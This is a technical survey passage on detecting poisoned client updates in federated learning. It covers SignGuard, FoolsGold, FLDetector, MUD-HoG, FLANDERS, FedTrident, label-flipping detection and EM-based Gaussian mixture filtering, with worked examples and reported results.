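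*Secure-CHG* (2026) notes that late in training, the average update shrinks towards zero and is mostly noise. An honest update then has a negative cosine with the average about half the time, and so does an update that an attacker made from random noise, so the sign of the cosine can't distinguish them. The figure of one half holds only if the server leaves the client's own update out of the average. With 50 unrelated updates of equal length, each has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, with the average of all 50 because the average includes it, and a server could mistake this for agreement between clients.

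*FedRG* (2026) uses the von Mises-Fisher distribution in federated learning to find wrong labels. It models the network's internal representations of individual training examples, not the directions of client updates. A single von Mises-Fisher distribution would be a crude model of update directions when clients have heterogeneous data, since it has only one mean direction and spreads equally on all sides of it.

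### SignGuard: counting signs

Xu and colleagues designed SignGuard in response to Little is Enough, an attack that cosine similarity can fail to detect. For each parameter $j$, the attackers estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest clients' values, and all send $\mu_j - z\sigma_j$, where $z$ is a small number.

Suppose the honest values average 0.1 on half of the parameters and −0.1 on the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 on every parameter. With $z = 0.3$, the malicious update is −0.2 on the first half and −0.4 on the second. Its cosine with the honest average is 0.32, while that of a typical honest update, which is mostly noise, is only 0.10. The malicious update is also only about a third as long as an honest one. It does harm because the honest clients' noise largely cancels out in the average, while the malicious clients all shift the average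 in the same direction. Xu and colleagues proved that such an update can be both closer to the honest average and better aligned with it than some honest updates are.

The signs give it away, however. Every entry of the malicious update is negative, while about half of the entries in an honest update are positive. SignGuard combines this observation with a check on the norm:

1. The server computes the median norm $M$ and keeps the clients whose norms lie between $0.1M$ and $3M$.
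2. It picks 10 per cent of the parameters at random and computes the shares of positive, negative and zero entries in each update.
3. It groups clients with similar shares, using a clustering algorithm called Mean-Shift, and keeps the largest group.
4. It takes the clients that passed both filters, clips their updates to a norm of $M$, and averages the results.

The SignGuard-Sim variant uses a cosine similarity alongside the three shares in step 2. Neither version requires knowing how many clients are malicious or tracking clients across rounds.

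The main experiments used 50 clients with IID data, 10 of them malicious. The table gives the model's best CIFAR-10 accuracy during training, in percent. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one, and in these tests it was given the number of malicious clients. In the Min-Max attack, the malicious update is as far from the honest average as possible while staying no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

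| Attack | Plain average | Multi-Krum | SignGuard | SignGuard-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| Random noise | 44.5 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
| Sign flipping | 79.6 | 92.4 | 88.6 | 92.5 |
| Little is Enough | 55.9 | 42.6 | 92.9 | 92.6 |
| Min-Max | 23.8 | 21.2 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Plain SignGuard did worst against sign flipping, the simplest of these attacks. The network's honest gradients had nearly equal numbers of positive and negative entries, so flipping every sign hardly changed the proportion of each.

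Xu and colleagues also report how many updates passed the filters, which shows how well SignGuard detects malicious updates. Under sign flipping, the plain version rejected 61 per cent of the malicious updates and 31 per cent of the honest ones. With 40 honest clients and 10 malicious ones, only about a third of the rejected updates were malicious. With the cosine added, SignGuard rejected 90 per cent of the malicious updates and 24 per cent of the honest ones. Under Little is Enough, both versions rejected every malicious update, but adding the cosine raised the share of honest updates rejected from 5 to 23 per cent. Rejecting a quarter of the honest clients hardly affected accuracy here because all clients had similar data. Xu and colleagues report that SignGuard-Sim also kept the model accurate with heterogeneous data, but they warn that it can then reject more honest clients.

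Another experiment tested SignGuard-Sim with parts removed, against updates that were both reversed and scaled. Accuracy was 44 per cent with the norm filter alone and 25 per cent with the clustering alone, but 92 per cent with both. The norm filter limited the attacker to scaling its updates by a factor of 3. Without the filter, the attacker scaled them by a factor of 100, so the few malicious updates that got past the clustering could do severe damage.

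### FoolsGold: suspecting clients who agree

SignGuard trusts the largest group of similar clients. This fails against an attacker who creates enough fake clients, known as sybils, to form the largest group. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, made the opposite assumption. Sybils share one goal, so their updates should be more alike than those of honest clients, who each have their own data. Their defence, FoolsGold, reduces the weight of clients who resemble each other too closely:

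1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far, because noise can make two sybils' updates look different in any one round.
2. It computes the cosine $c_{ij}$ between the totals of every pair of clients, and records each client's highest cosine, $v_i = \max_j c_{ij}$.
3. If client $j$ has a higher maximum than client $i$, the server multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$ when it scores client $i$. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning. It protects honest clients who happen to resemble a sybil.
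4. Each client gets a preliminary weight of $1 - \max_j c_{ij}$. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
5. It replaces each weight $\alpha$ with $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + 0.5$, cutting off the result at 0 and 1, so that most weights end up at one extreme or the other.

For example, suppose two sybils have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each other. Honest client A has a similarity of 0.7 with both sybils, and honest client B has a similarity of 0.1 with every other client. The sybils end up with a weight of 0 and B with a weight of 1. Client A gets 0.46, but would get 0 without pardoning.

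FoolsGold does not need an honest majority. In one test on MNIST, it withstood 990 sybils with only 10 honest clients. In another, each of 10 honest clients held images of a single digit, and sybils with identical data labelled 1s as 7s. The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all failed as the number of sybils grew, but FoolsGold still worked with nine sybils.

FoolsGold was weakest against a single attacker, because it looks for clients whose updates resemble each other. Fung and colleagues also excluded scaled updates from the attacks they considered, reasoning that defences based on update size already stop them. When they combined five sybils with a lone attacker who sent a scaled backdoor update, neither FoolsGold nor Multi-Krum could stop both attacks alone, but the two defences together did.

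Sybils can also disguise the similarity of their updates. One adds a random vector to its update and another subtracts the same vector, so the cosine similarity between their updates falls but the sum stays the same. This attack succeeded on MNIST when the server compared all parameters. It failed when the server compared only the 10 per cent with the most influence on the model's output, because the attackers had hidden the random vector in parameters with little influence. When the server compared only 1 per cent, the model's accuracy began to fall because honest clients' updates also looked alike on so few parameters.

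Honest clients can look alike for other reasons. In the model above, the cosine between two honest updates is $1/(1+r^2)$, so it will be close to 1 for clients with similar data and little noise, perhaps because they train on large batches. Fung and colleagues tested clients with identical data distributions, and the attack succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. However, their small batches made the honest updates differ, and a low attack success rate does not rule out false positives. In a test on network traffic with one attacker, FoolsGold penalised an honest client for supposedly colluding with that attacker.

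Röder, Babu and Schleif (2026), in *Federated Attack Campaign Detection via Contrastive Encoding of Threat Indicators*, used such similarities between honest clients. Their clients are organisations that train a shared detector of cyberattacks. Organisations targeted by the same hackers tend to send updates in similar directions, so the server can group them by cosine similarity to find out which ones face the same campaign. Most of this grouping came from differences in the clients' data and appeared even without the extra training step that Röder and colleagues designed to strengthen it. FoolsGold could mistake organisations in the same group for colluding attackers.

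### Recent tests of norm and direction

*Coward* (2025) examined gradient norm and direction in a system with very heterogeneous data and one client planting a backdoor. The malicious client's gradient norm was slightly smaller than those of most honest clients, and its direction did not stand out because the honest clients' directions varied so much.

Veiga, Morais and colleagues (2026), in *MONZA*, tested a detector that relies mainly on cosines. The server scores each client by its average cosine with all the others and flags any client more than one standard deviation below the mean score. If the cosines are almost identical, with a standard deviation below 0.001, the server scores clients by an L2 norm instead. It excludes a flagged client for two rounds the first time, four the second time and eight the third.

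The test had 100 clients with heterogeneous data (Dirichlet parameter 0.2), and 30 of them were malicious. In each round, a malicious client could flip labels, send random values, send zeros or shuffle the parameters within layers. The final model reached 54.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for an earlier defence called zPROBE and 55 per cent for plain averaging without attackers.

This is close to the best result that could be expected, but the accuracy does not show how many honest clients MONZA excluded. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, the threshold would flag about 16 per cent of clients in a round with no attackers. The growing penalties would then be largest for honest clients whose unusual data got them flagged repeatedly.

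MONZA also compares the clients' complete models instead of their updates, so the parameters that all clients start the round with dominate the comparison. Suppose the shared model has a norm of 100, and two clients apply opposite updates of norm 1, both at right angles to it. The cosine between the updates is −1, but the cosine between the resulting models is 0.9998. This may be why MONZA needs a backup for rounds in which all the cosines look the same. Subtracting the shared model before computing the cosines would remove this problem with almost no extra computation.

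## Measuring particular layers and following clients over time

When MONZA compares complete models, the parameters that all clients share obscure the differences between clients. Similarly, an attack that changes only a few thousand of an update's several million parameters barely changes the norm and cosine of the whole update. The server can instead measure only the part of the network that the attack affects. It can also follow each client over many rounds, so that small deviations in the same direction add up.

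### How a large model hides an attack

ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, has about 11 million parameters. Its last layer has one output neuron per class, which computes the score for that class from 512 inputs. Two of these neurons together have 1,026 parameters (512 weights and one constant each). Suppose every entry of an honest update is 0.001 in size. A malicious client sends the same update, except that it reverses the signs of the 1,026 entries for two output neurons and makes them ten times as large.

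| Part measured | Honest norm | Malicious norm | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 3.317 | 3.332 | 0.994 |
| Two output neurons | 0.032 | 0.320 | −1 |

The attack lengthens the whole update by less than half a per cent. Honest clients' updates differ in length by far more than that, so the server could detect the attack only by examining the two neurons.

*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect with a real attack. One client trained ResNet-18 on its share of CIFAR-10 twice, first with correct labels and then with its cats labelled as dogs.

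| Part measured | Norm, honest labels | Norm, flipped labels | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.4° |
| Output layer | 72.9 | 100.2 | 69° |
| Cat and dog neurons | 23.4 | 64.4 | 115° |

For the other eight output neurons, the angle was only 18°. The dilution may be milder in other networks. If all parameters in this network had changed by similar amounts, the whole update would have been about 46 times as long as its output-layer part. It was 4,800 times as long, so some very large entries outside the output layer must have dominated it. Jebreel and colleagues could tell good updates from bad ones without singling out any layer, in a network of only 22,000 parameters trained on IID data.

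### Why flipped labels mark two output neurons

The error of output neuron $i$ is the predicted probability of its class minus the label, $\delta_i = p_i - y_i$. The gradient with respect to the neuron's weights is

$$\nabla w_i = \delta_i\, a$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer before. All output neurons receive the same $a$, so their gradients for a given image differ only in the error. Suppose the model sees a picture of a dog and gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, "cat" 0.2 and the other eight classes 0.0125 each.

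| Neuron | Error if labelled "dog" | Error if labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Cat | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Each other class | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

The false label reverses and enlarges the gradients of the dog and cat neurons and leaves the other eight unchanged. As training goes on, the errors of the other neurons shrink because all clients train them toward the same outputs. The dog and cat neurons keep large errors because honest and malicious clients push their weights in opposite directions. The attack is harder to see in earlier layers because their gradients mix the errors of all the output neurons, and the first layers mostly detect features that many classes share. DeMAC's GradScore also uses the last layer, but a single norm for the layer still combines the gradients of the attacked classes with those of the rest.

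The server does not know which classes the attacker chose, so Jebreel and colleagues add up the gradient norms of each output neuron over all clients and take the two neurons with the highest totals. They then use k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres, to divide the clients into two clusters by their gradients for these neurons. The server excludes the cluster that is smaller, more tightly packed, or both, since attackers with a common goal send similar gradients.

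This defence withstood label flipping on CIFAR-10 even when half of the clients were malicious. In the same study, FoolsGold failed on MNIST with IID data. Honest clients' output-layer gradients were so alike that FoolsGold penalised them, and the attack succeeded almost every time. Fung and colleagues did not find this failure in their own test with identical data distributions.

However, k-means always returns two clusters, so the server excludes some clients in every round, even if all of them are honest. The method also needs a different procedure when each client holds only one class, because an attacker who labels its 7s as 1s then closely resembles an honest client who holds only 1s. The server instead looks for two clusters with the same dominant neuron and excludes the smaller one. This produced no false positives on MNIST, but it requires fewer attackers than honest clients who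 hold the target class. The server also has to know which procedure to use. Jebreel and colleagues suggest asking clients which classes they hold, but malicious clients could lie.

### FedTrident

*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) develops the idea for cars that train a shared classifier of road conditions from camera images. A malicious car might label water on the road as a dry surface. In each round, the server does the following.

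1. For each client $k$ and output neuron $l$, it computes $\Delta_{k,l}$, the change in that neuron's parameters.
2. It averages these changes over the $M$ clients in the round to get $\mu_l$, and measures how much the clients disagree about the neuron's direction: $I_l = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_k \cos(\Delta_{k,l}, \mu_l)$.
3. It gives each neuron the score $S_l = (1 + I_l)\sum_k \lVert \Delta_{k,l}\rVert_2$ and takes the two neurons with the highest scores as the attacked classes.
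4. It uses the parameter changes of these two neurons as each client's feature vector, and fits a Gaussian mixture, a kind of mixture model, with two groups.
5. It treats the denser group as malicious and averages the other clients' models with equal weights, so that a client gains nothing by lying about how much data it has.

The disagreement $I_l$ usually lies between 0 and 1, so it can at most double a neuron's score, and the norms still largely determine which neurons the server picks.

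A client also has a rating, which starts at 0.80 and can rise to 1. Each round the client passes adds 0.05. The first failure lowers the rating by 0.15, a second in a row by 0.30 and a third by 0.45, so three failures in a row reduce a new client's rating to zero. The server then excludes the client permanently and subtracts its accumulated past updates, divided by the number of clients per round, from the shared model. If the detector flagged an honest client at random more than about a fifth of the time, the client's rating would fall on average, and the server would probably exclude it eventually.

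Liu and Papadimitratos simulated 100 cars, 30 of them malicious, and 20 of the 100 took part in each of 60 rounds. The table gives percentages averaged over six networks and three classification tasks. Attack success is the share of images from the attacked class that the model assigns to the attacker's target class.

| Setting | Recall on the attacked class | Attack success | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
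| No attack, plain average | 76.3 | 5.2 | 80.3 |
| Attack, plain average | 33.4 | 40.9 | 70.7 |
| Attack, FedTrident | 81.1 | 3.4 | 79.1 |

The server selects the suspicious neurons again in each round, so FedTrident also worked against attackers who changed their target class after ten rounds, keeping attack success below 5 per cent. In a task with 27 classes, attack success averaged 0.6 per cent, compared with 10.2 per cent for the best earlier defence.

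When ResNet-18 classified road friction under attack, recall was 61 per cent with detection alone, 75 per cent when the server also excluded the detected clients, and 88 per cent when it subtracted their past updates too. Recall without an attack was 72 per cent, so the higher recall under attack may be a sign of overcorrection. Subtracting updates that trained the model to label water as dry may make it predict water too often.

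Liu and Papadimitratos report no false positive rate, so it is unclear how many honest cars the server excluded. Their most heterogeneous data had a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0, a setting that Jebreel and colleagues call mild. Both defences also depend on the attack affecting the output neurons, so an attacker who alters other layers directly could evade both defences.

### FLDetector: predicting the next update

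FedTrident's ratings use a client's history only to count past verdicts, but the updates themselves contain more information. Random noise partly cancels over several rounds, while a deliberate push in one direction accumulates. The server can also compare a client with its own past. An honest client with rare data may differ from the others in every round, but it should differ in a consistent way.

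Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, test this consistency by predicting each client's next update. An honest client's gradient changes between rounds because the shared model has moved, so the server predicts

$$\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H^t (w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $g_i^{t-1}$ is what client $i$ sent in the previous round. The matrix $\hat H^t$ estimates the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move.

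Suppose a client has one parameter and the loss $(w-3)^2$, so its gradient is $2(w-3)$ and its Hessian is 2. When the model moves from 0 to 1, the server predicts the new gradient by adding the Hessian times the change in the model to the old gradient. This gives −6 + 2 × 1 = −4, which matches the gradient the client sends. If a malicious client with the same data reverses its gradients, it sends 6 and then 4. The server predicts 6 + 2 × 1 = 8 for the second gradient, an error of 4.

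For a model with a million parameters, the full Hessian would have a trillion entries, so FLDetector uses L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the product $\hat H^t(w_t - w_{t-1})$ from recent changes in the shared model and in the combined update. FLDetector uses the same $\hat H^t$ for all clients, which is a poor approximation if their data differ a lot.

To compute each client's suspicion score, the server measures the distance between the client's predicted and actual update, divides it by the sum of all clients' distances in that round, and averages the result over the last ten rounds. It then runs a statistical test for whether the scores form more than one cluster. If they do, the server splits the clients into two clusters with k-means and flags those in the cluster with the higher scores. If they do not, FLDetector flags nobody, an outcome that the method of Jebreel and colleagues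 does not allow.

In the main tests, 28 per cent of the clients were malicious. For CIFAR-10, the table lists the percentage of malicious clients flagged, followed by the percentage of honest clients flagged. In the untargeted attack, malicious clients optimise their updates against the server's aggregation rule. In this version of Little is Enough, the attackers hide a backdoor within the normal range of updates.

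| Attack | Server uses plain average | Server uses median |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| Scaled backdoor | 86 / 11 | 100 / 0 |
| Backdoor split among clients | 89 / 11 | 100 / 0 |
| Little is Enough | 64 / 14 | 93 / 15 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the median helps because it keeps malicious updates from distorting the combined update, which the server uses to estimate the Hessian. Under plain averaging, an attack can also succeed when the detector misses only a few clients. On MNIST, FLDetector caught 25 of the 28 clients that sent scaled backdoor updates, but after the server removed those 25 and retrained, the backdoor still worked 99.6 per cent of the time.

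Zhang and colleagues also ran the procedure with each update's norm in place of the prediction error. With the median on CIFAR-10, this classified every client correctly under the scaled backdoor and every client wrongly under the untargeted attack. The norm separated the two groups perfectly in both cases, but the procedure always flags the higher values, and under the untargeted attack the honest updates had the larger norms.

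FLDetector should be weakest against label flipping, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. A client that trains normally on false labels sends gradients correctly computed from those labels, and these are as predictable as an honest client's. Detection accuracy also fell when the clients' data became too uneven, and Liu and Papadimitratos likewise judge FLDetector weak in that setting. Dou and colleagues found false alarms in runs without any attacker, which is consistent with this weakness.

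### MUD-HoG: separating malicious from unreliable clients

A server cannot tell from a single suspicion score whether a client is malicious or merely has poor data. In *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022) try to separate the two with a method called MUD-HoG, which keeps two records of each client. The short history is the average of the client's last three updates, which smooths out noise. The long history is the sum of all its updates so far, which shows the direction in which the client has been pushing the model. The server applies four tests in order, each excluding clients that earlier tests identified as malicious.

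1. If a client's short history has a negative cosine with the median short history, the client is reversing its updates.
2. The server clusters the remaining short histories. The smaller cluster should contain clients who add noise and clients with poor data. The server sorts these clients by their distance from the median of the larger cluster, finds the widest gap and treats those beyond it as malicious.
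3. It splits the long histories into two clusters with k-means and treats the smaller one as clients who flip labels.
4. It sorts the remaining clients by the cosine between their short history and the median, finds the widest gap again and treats those on the far side as unreliable.

The server excludes a client after classifying it as malicious in two consecutive rounds. It halves the weight of unreliable clients but doesn't exclude them, because they may hold examples of classes that few other clients have.

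Gupta and colleagues tested MUD-HoG with 40 clients over 40 rounds on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. In runs with 11 malicious and 3 unreliable clients, it identified the clients that reversed their updates or added noise in round 4, the earliest its rules allowed. It identified the label flippers and the unreliable clients by round 6 at the latest. The reported detection ratios are the highest possible with these starting rounds, so MUD-HoG must have kept identifying all of these clients until the end. When the share of malicious clients rose from 12.5 to 47.5 per cent, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

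These detection rates are excellent, but every run contained at least three label flippers and one unreliable client. K-means always produces a smaller cluster and a sorted list always has a widest gap, so the third and fourth tests would flag someone even if all clients were honest and had good data. Gupta and colleagues give no false positive rate. Their unreliable clients had blurred images with correct labels, and clients with careless labels, like those in *Detect & Score*, would probably be harder to tell from label flippers.

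### FLANDERS: forecasting when most clients are malicious

MUD-HoG needs an honest majority because it compares clients with the median or looks for the smaller cluster. A method that compares each client with a forecast might not need one. In *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues propose such a method, FLANDERS, for untargeted attacks in which malicious clients far outnumber honest ones. They say FLDetector struggles with large numbers of malicious clients and very heterogeneous data.

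FLANDERS arranges the models from round $t$ in a matrix $\Theta_t$, with one row per parameter and one column per client. It forecasts the next matrix from the last one:

$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$$

The matrix $A$ captures how parameters influence one another, and $B$ does the same for clients. The server estimates both from past rounds by alternately fixing one and solving for the other. Each client's anomaly score is the distance between its actual model and its forecast model. The server keeps the $k$ clients with the lowest scores and passes their models to any aggregation rule. Before the next forecast, it replaces the flagged models with earlier ones from the same clients or with the shared model, so that poisoned models do not distort later forecasts. A client that behaves honestly again can therefore be accepted again.

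The method relies on honest models being more predictable than malicious ones. To check this, Gabrielli and colleagues followed one honest and one malicious client on MNIST for 50 rounds. Under each of four attacks, consecutive models from the honest client shared significantly more information than those from the malicious one. But a comparison of two clients cannot show how much predictability varies among honest clients, which determines the false positive rate.

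Forecasting does not remove every difficulty caused by a malicious majority. The first round has no history, so Gabrielli and colleagues recommend starting with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean or Krum, but these rules need an honest majority. If poisoned updates get through in that round, the server may then fail to recognise the clients that sent them. Choosing $k$ is also hard. If 80 of 100 clients are malicious, $k$ must be at most 20 to keep them all out, but with $k = 20$ and no attack, the server would discard 80 honest updates every round.

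### The cost of keeping histories

Histories take a lot of storage. With one million parameters at four bytes each, an update takes 4 megabytes. MUD-HoG stores four such vectors per client, or 16 gigabytes for 1,000 clients. Zhang and colleagues include only the histories of the shared model in their storage estimate for FLDetector, about 80 megabytes here, but the prediction formula also uses every client's last update, which adds 4 gigabytes. FedTrident also needs 4 gigabytes, for the accumulated updates that it may have to subtract. In FLANDERS, the matrix $A$ alone would have a trillion entries and take 4 terabytes, so a server could apply the method to a large network only by modelling a small part of the network. Histories would be much smaller if the server stored only the output layer. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, that layer takes about 20 kilobytes per client, compared with 44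 megabytes for the whole update.

Clients that rarely take part are harder to detect. If a server picks 100 of 10,000 clients per round, each client takes part about once every 100 rounds. FLDetector would need about 1,000 rounds to collect ten updates from a client, and the shared model would change so much between them that FLDetector would predict the client's updates poorly. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by having every client take part in every round. FedTrident would need about 300 rounds to exclude a new malicious client, even if it flagged the client every time the client took part.

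FLANDERS scores clients with no recent history by the distance between their model and the current shared model. This distance is the norm of the update, so it cannot reveal a reversed update. In the example above, 99 per cent of the clients in a typical round would be scored this way. The server ranks these norms together with the forecast errors of returning clients, although the two may differ in scale.

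Clients can also turn malicious late, after building up a good record. MUD-HoG's long history sums a client's updates, so ten malicious rounds after 100 honest ones make up only about 9 per cent of the sum if all the updates have the same magnitude. Gupta and colleagues assume that attackers attack in every round, and they leave clients that change roles to future work. In FedTrident, a client with a full rating can fail three times in a row before a fourth failure excludes it.

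FLDetector reacts faster because its score covers only ten rounds. When clients began attacking in round 50 of a test by Zhang and colleagues, FLDetector detected them around round 60. But every detection restarts training, so an attack detected in round 1,900 of 2,000 would make the server redo nearly all of its work.

All of these records depend on each client keeping the same identity. FedTrident relies on digital credentials for vehicles, which let the server link a car's updates across rounds. Where anyone can join, an attacker can abandon a flagged client and return as a new one with no history.

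## Sorting clients without labels: Gaussian mixtures and the EM algorithm

After measuring each client, the server has to decide which values are suspicious. A mixture model estimates the probability that a client belongs to each group, whereas k-means assigns every client to one of two clusters, even if the client lies almost exactly between them. The mixture model assumes that each group has its own typical values and spread, and it estimates these without any examples of honest or malicious clients. FedTrident fits such a model to features of two output neurons, but the method works with any feature vector.

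### A model with two groups

Suppose the server describes client $i$ by one number $x_i$, such as the norm of its update. A two-group Gaussian mixture assumes that a client belongs to group $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and that the numbers within the group follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. The density of $x$ is then

$$p(x) = \pi_1 N(x; \mu_1, \sigma_1^2) + \pi_2 N(x; \mu_2, \sigma_2^2), \qquad N(x;\mu,\sigma^2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

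The shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ add up to 1. If the server knew the shares, means and variances, Bayes' rule would give the probability that client $i$ belongs to group $k$:

$$r_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k N(x_i; \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)}{\pi_1 N(x_i; \mu_1, \sigma_1^2) + \pi_2 N(x_i; \mu_2, \sigma_2^2)}$$

This probability is called the group's responsibility for the client. Conversely, if the server had each client's group, it could compute each group's share, mean and variance. It has neither the group assignments nor these parameters, so it has to estimate both together.

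With several statistics per client, $x_i$ and $\mu_k$ become vectors and the variance becomes a covariance matrix. Many systems keep only the diagonal of this matrix, which treats the statistics as independent within each group.

### Deriving the two steps

The server looks for the parameters that make the observed numbers most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \left( \sum_{k} \pi_k N(x_i; \mu_k, \sigma_k^2) \right)$$

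Setting the derivative with respect to $\mu_k$ to zero gives

$$\sum_i r_{ik}\, \frac{x_i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k^2} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu_k = \frac{\sum_i r_{ik}\, x_i}{\sum_i r_{ik}}$$

The best mean is an average of all clients, weighted by responsibility. This is not yet a solution, because the responsibilities themselves depend on the means. The EM algorithm gets around this by computing the responsibilities from the current parameters and then holding them fixed while it updates the parameters:

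1. **E-step.** Compute $r_{ik}$ for every client and group.
2. **M-step.** Let $N_k = \sum_i r_{ik}$, the effective number of clients in group $k$, and set

$$\pi_k = \frac{N_k}{n}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_i r_{ik}\, x_i, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_i r_{ik}\,(x_i - \mu_k)^2$$

The server repeats the two steps until the log-likelihood barely changes. Suppose six clients have norms of 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 7. The server starts with equal shares, means of 1 and 7, and variances of 4. The table shows the responsibility of the group with the larger mean.

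| Norm | First E-step | Second E-step | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2 (both clients) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the first M-step, the means are 2.1 and 5.6. They end up at about 2.0 and 6.0, with variances of 0.5 and 1.1.

For detection, the server runs the EM steps, and each client is a single data point. "Federated EM" often refers to something different, as in *A Federated Generalized Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Mixture Models* (2026), where the clients run these steps on their own data.

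### What EM guarantees

The likelihood never falls from one iteration to the next. To see why, take any weights $q_{ik}$ that add up to 1 for each client. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\log \sum_k \pi_k N(x_i;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2) \;\ge\; \sum_k q_{ik} \log \frac{\pi_k N(x_i;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)}{q_{ik}}$$

The two sides are equal when the weights are the responsibilities, so the E-step raises the lower bound until it equals the likelihood. The M-step then chooses the parameters that maximize the bound. Because the likelihood is never below the bound, it cannot decrease.

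EM can still miss the best solution. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proves that with three or more groups, EM can get stuck in a poor solution even if the groups are far apart and the data unlimited. In the paper's example, one fitted group covers two real groups while the other two fitted groups split the third. The more groups there are, the more likely a random start is to end in a poor solution. This matters if the server fits a separate group for unreliable clients.

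Two groups are easier, but the starting values still matter. If both groups start with the same mean and variance, each group's responsibility is the same for every client, and EM never separates them. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) recommends running EM from several starting points and keeping the solution with the highest likelihood.

That advice can backfire when the server also estimates the variances, because the likelihood can then grow without limit, as Jin and colleagues note. In the example with six clients, one group could centre on the client with norm 7 and shrink around it while the other group covers the remaining five. Once the shrinking group's standard deviation falls below about 0.27, this solution has a higher likelihood than the sensible one, and the likelihood keeps rising as the group shrinks further. The usual remedy is to set a minimum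 variance.

Even with the best solution, the server needs a further assumption to call either group malicious. EM would produce the same groups if the clients with norms of 5 and 7 were hospitals with unusual patients.

### FLANDRE: dropping the more distant group

In *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026) assume that the group farther from the shared model is the bad one. Their clients are gateways that monitor the traffic of internet-connected devices and together train an intrusion detector. The traffic is unlabeled, so the detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything else. If a device is already infected, its traffic gets into the gateway's training data, and the detector may learn to accept it.

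Such compromised clients train as instructed, but on contaminated data. They do not attack the shared model on purpose, so they are closer to unreliable clients than to malicious ones. The method is called FLANDRE.

1. During a warm-up period, the server averages all updates.
2. After that, it computes the distance $d_i = \lVert w_i^t - w^{t-1}\rVert$ between each client's model and the previous global model.
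3. It fits a two-group mixture to these distances with EM and assigns each client to the group with the higher responsibility.
4. It discards the group with the larger average distance and averages the other clients' updates, weighted by the amount of data.

This distance is simply the norm of the update, so FLANDRE cannot detect reversed updates.

In the main test, 100 clients took part in every round. Malicious traffic made up 10 per cent of all training data and half of each compromised client's data, so about 20 clients were compromised. The table shows F1 scores on three collections of network traffic.

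| Training method | ToN_IoT | NF-UQ-NIDS | IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLANDRE | 0.969 | 0.838 | 0.823 |
| Federated, no filtering | 0.948 | 0.779 | 0.630 |
| Centralised, same data | 0.925 | 0.797 | 0.590 |
| Centralised, clean data | 0.973 | 0.831 | 0.876 |

These scores measure how well the finished intrusion detector performs, not how well the server identifies compromised clients. Each is the best score at any point in training, averaged over 20 runs, and an operator without labelled test data would not know when to stop training. Kamiguchi and Nishio scored all methods this way, and FLANDRE's scores stayed fairly steady during training, so the comparison is probably fair.

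They scored client identification separately, and identification was almost perfect on ToN_IoT and still accurate on the other two datasets. Filtering helped most on IDS2018, where it raised the F1 score by 0.19. On ToN_IoT, the gain was only 0.02 because federated training without filtering already worked well.

Kamiguchi and Nishio also raised contamination on ToN_IoT to as much as 40 per cent. Half of each compromised client's data was malicious, so at 25 per cent contamination half of the clients were compromised. They report F1 scores within 0.005 of those from training on clean data, and describe the method as robust, particularly when fewer than half of the clients were compromised. In another test, they kept contamination at 10 per cent but spread it over more or fewer clients, and FLANDRE's results hardly changed.

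A variant called FLANDRE-R replaces the distance with the learned radius of the intrusion detector's sphere around normal traffic. It was nearly as good on ToN_IoT but less reliable on the other datasets. A malicious client could also easily report a false radius.

All honest clients in these tests drew their data from the same pool of normal traffic, so their updates probably had similar norms. Kamiguchi and Nishio leave heterogeneous data to future work. A factory gateway with unusual but harmless traffic might fall into the distant group every round, and the detector would never learn that its traffic is normal.

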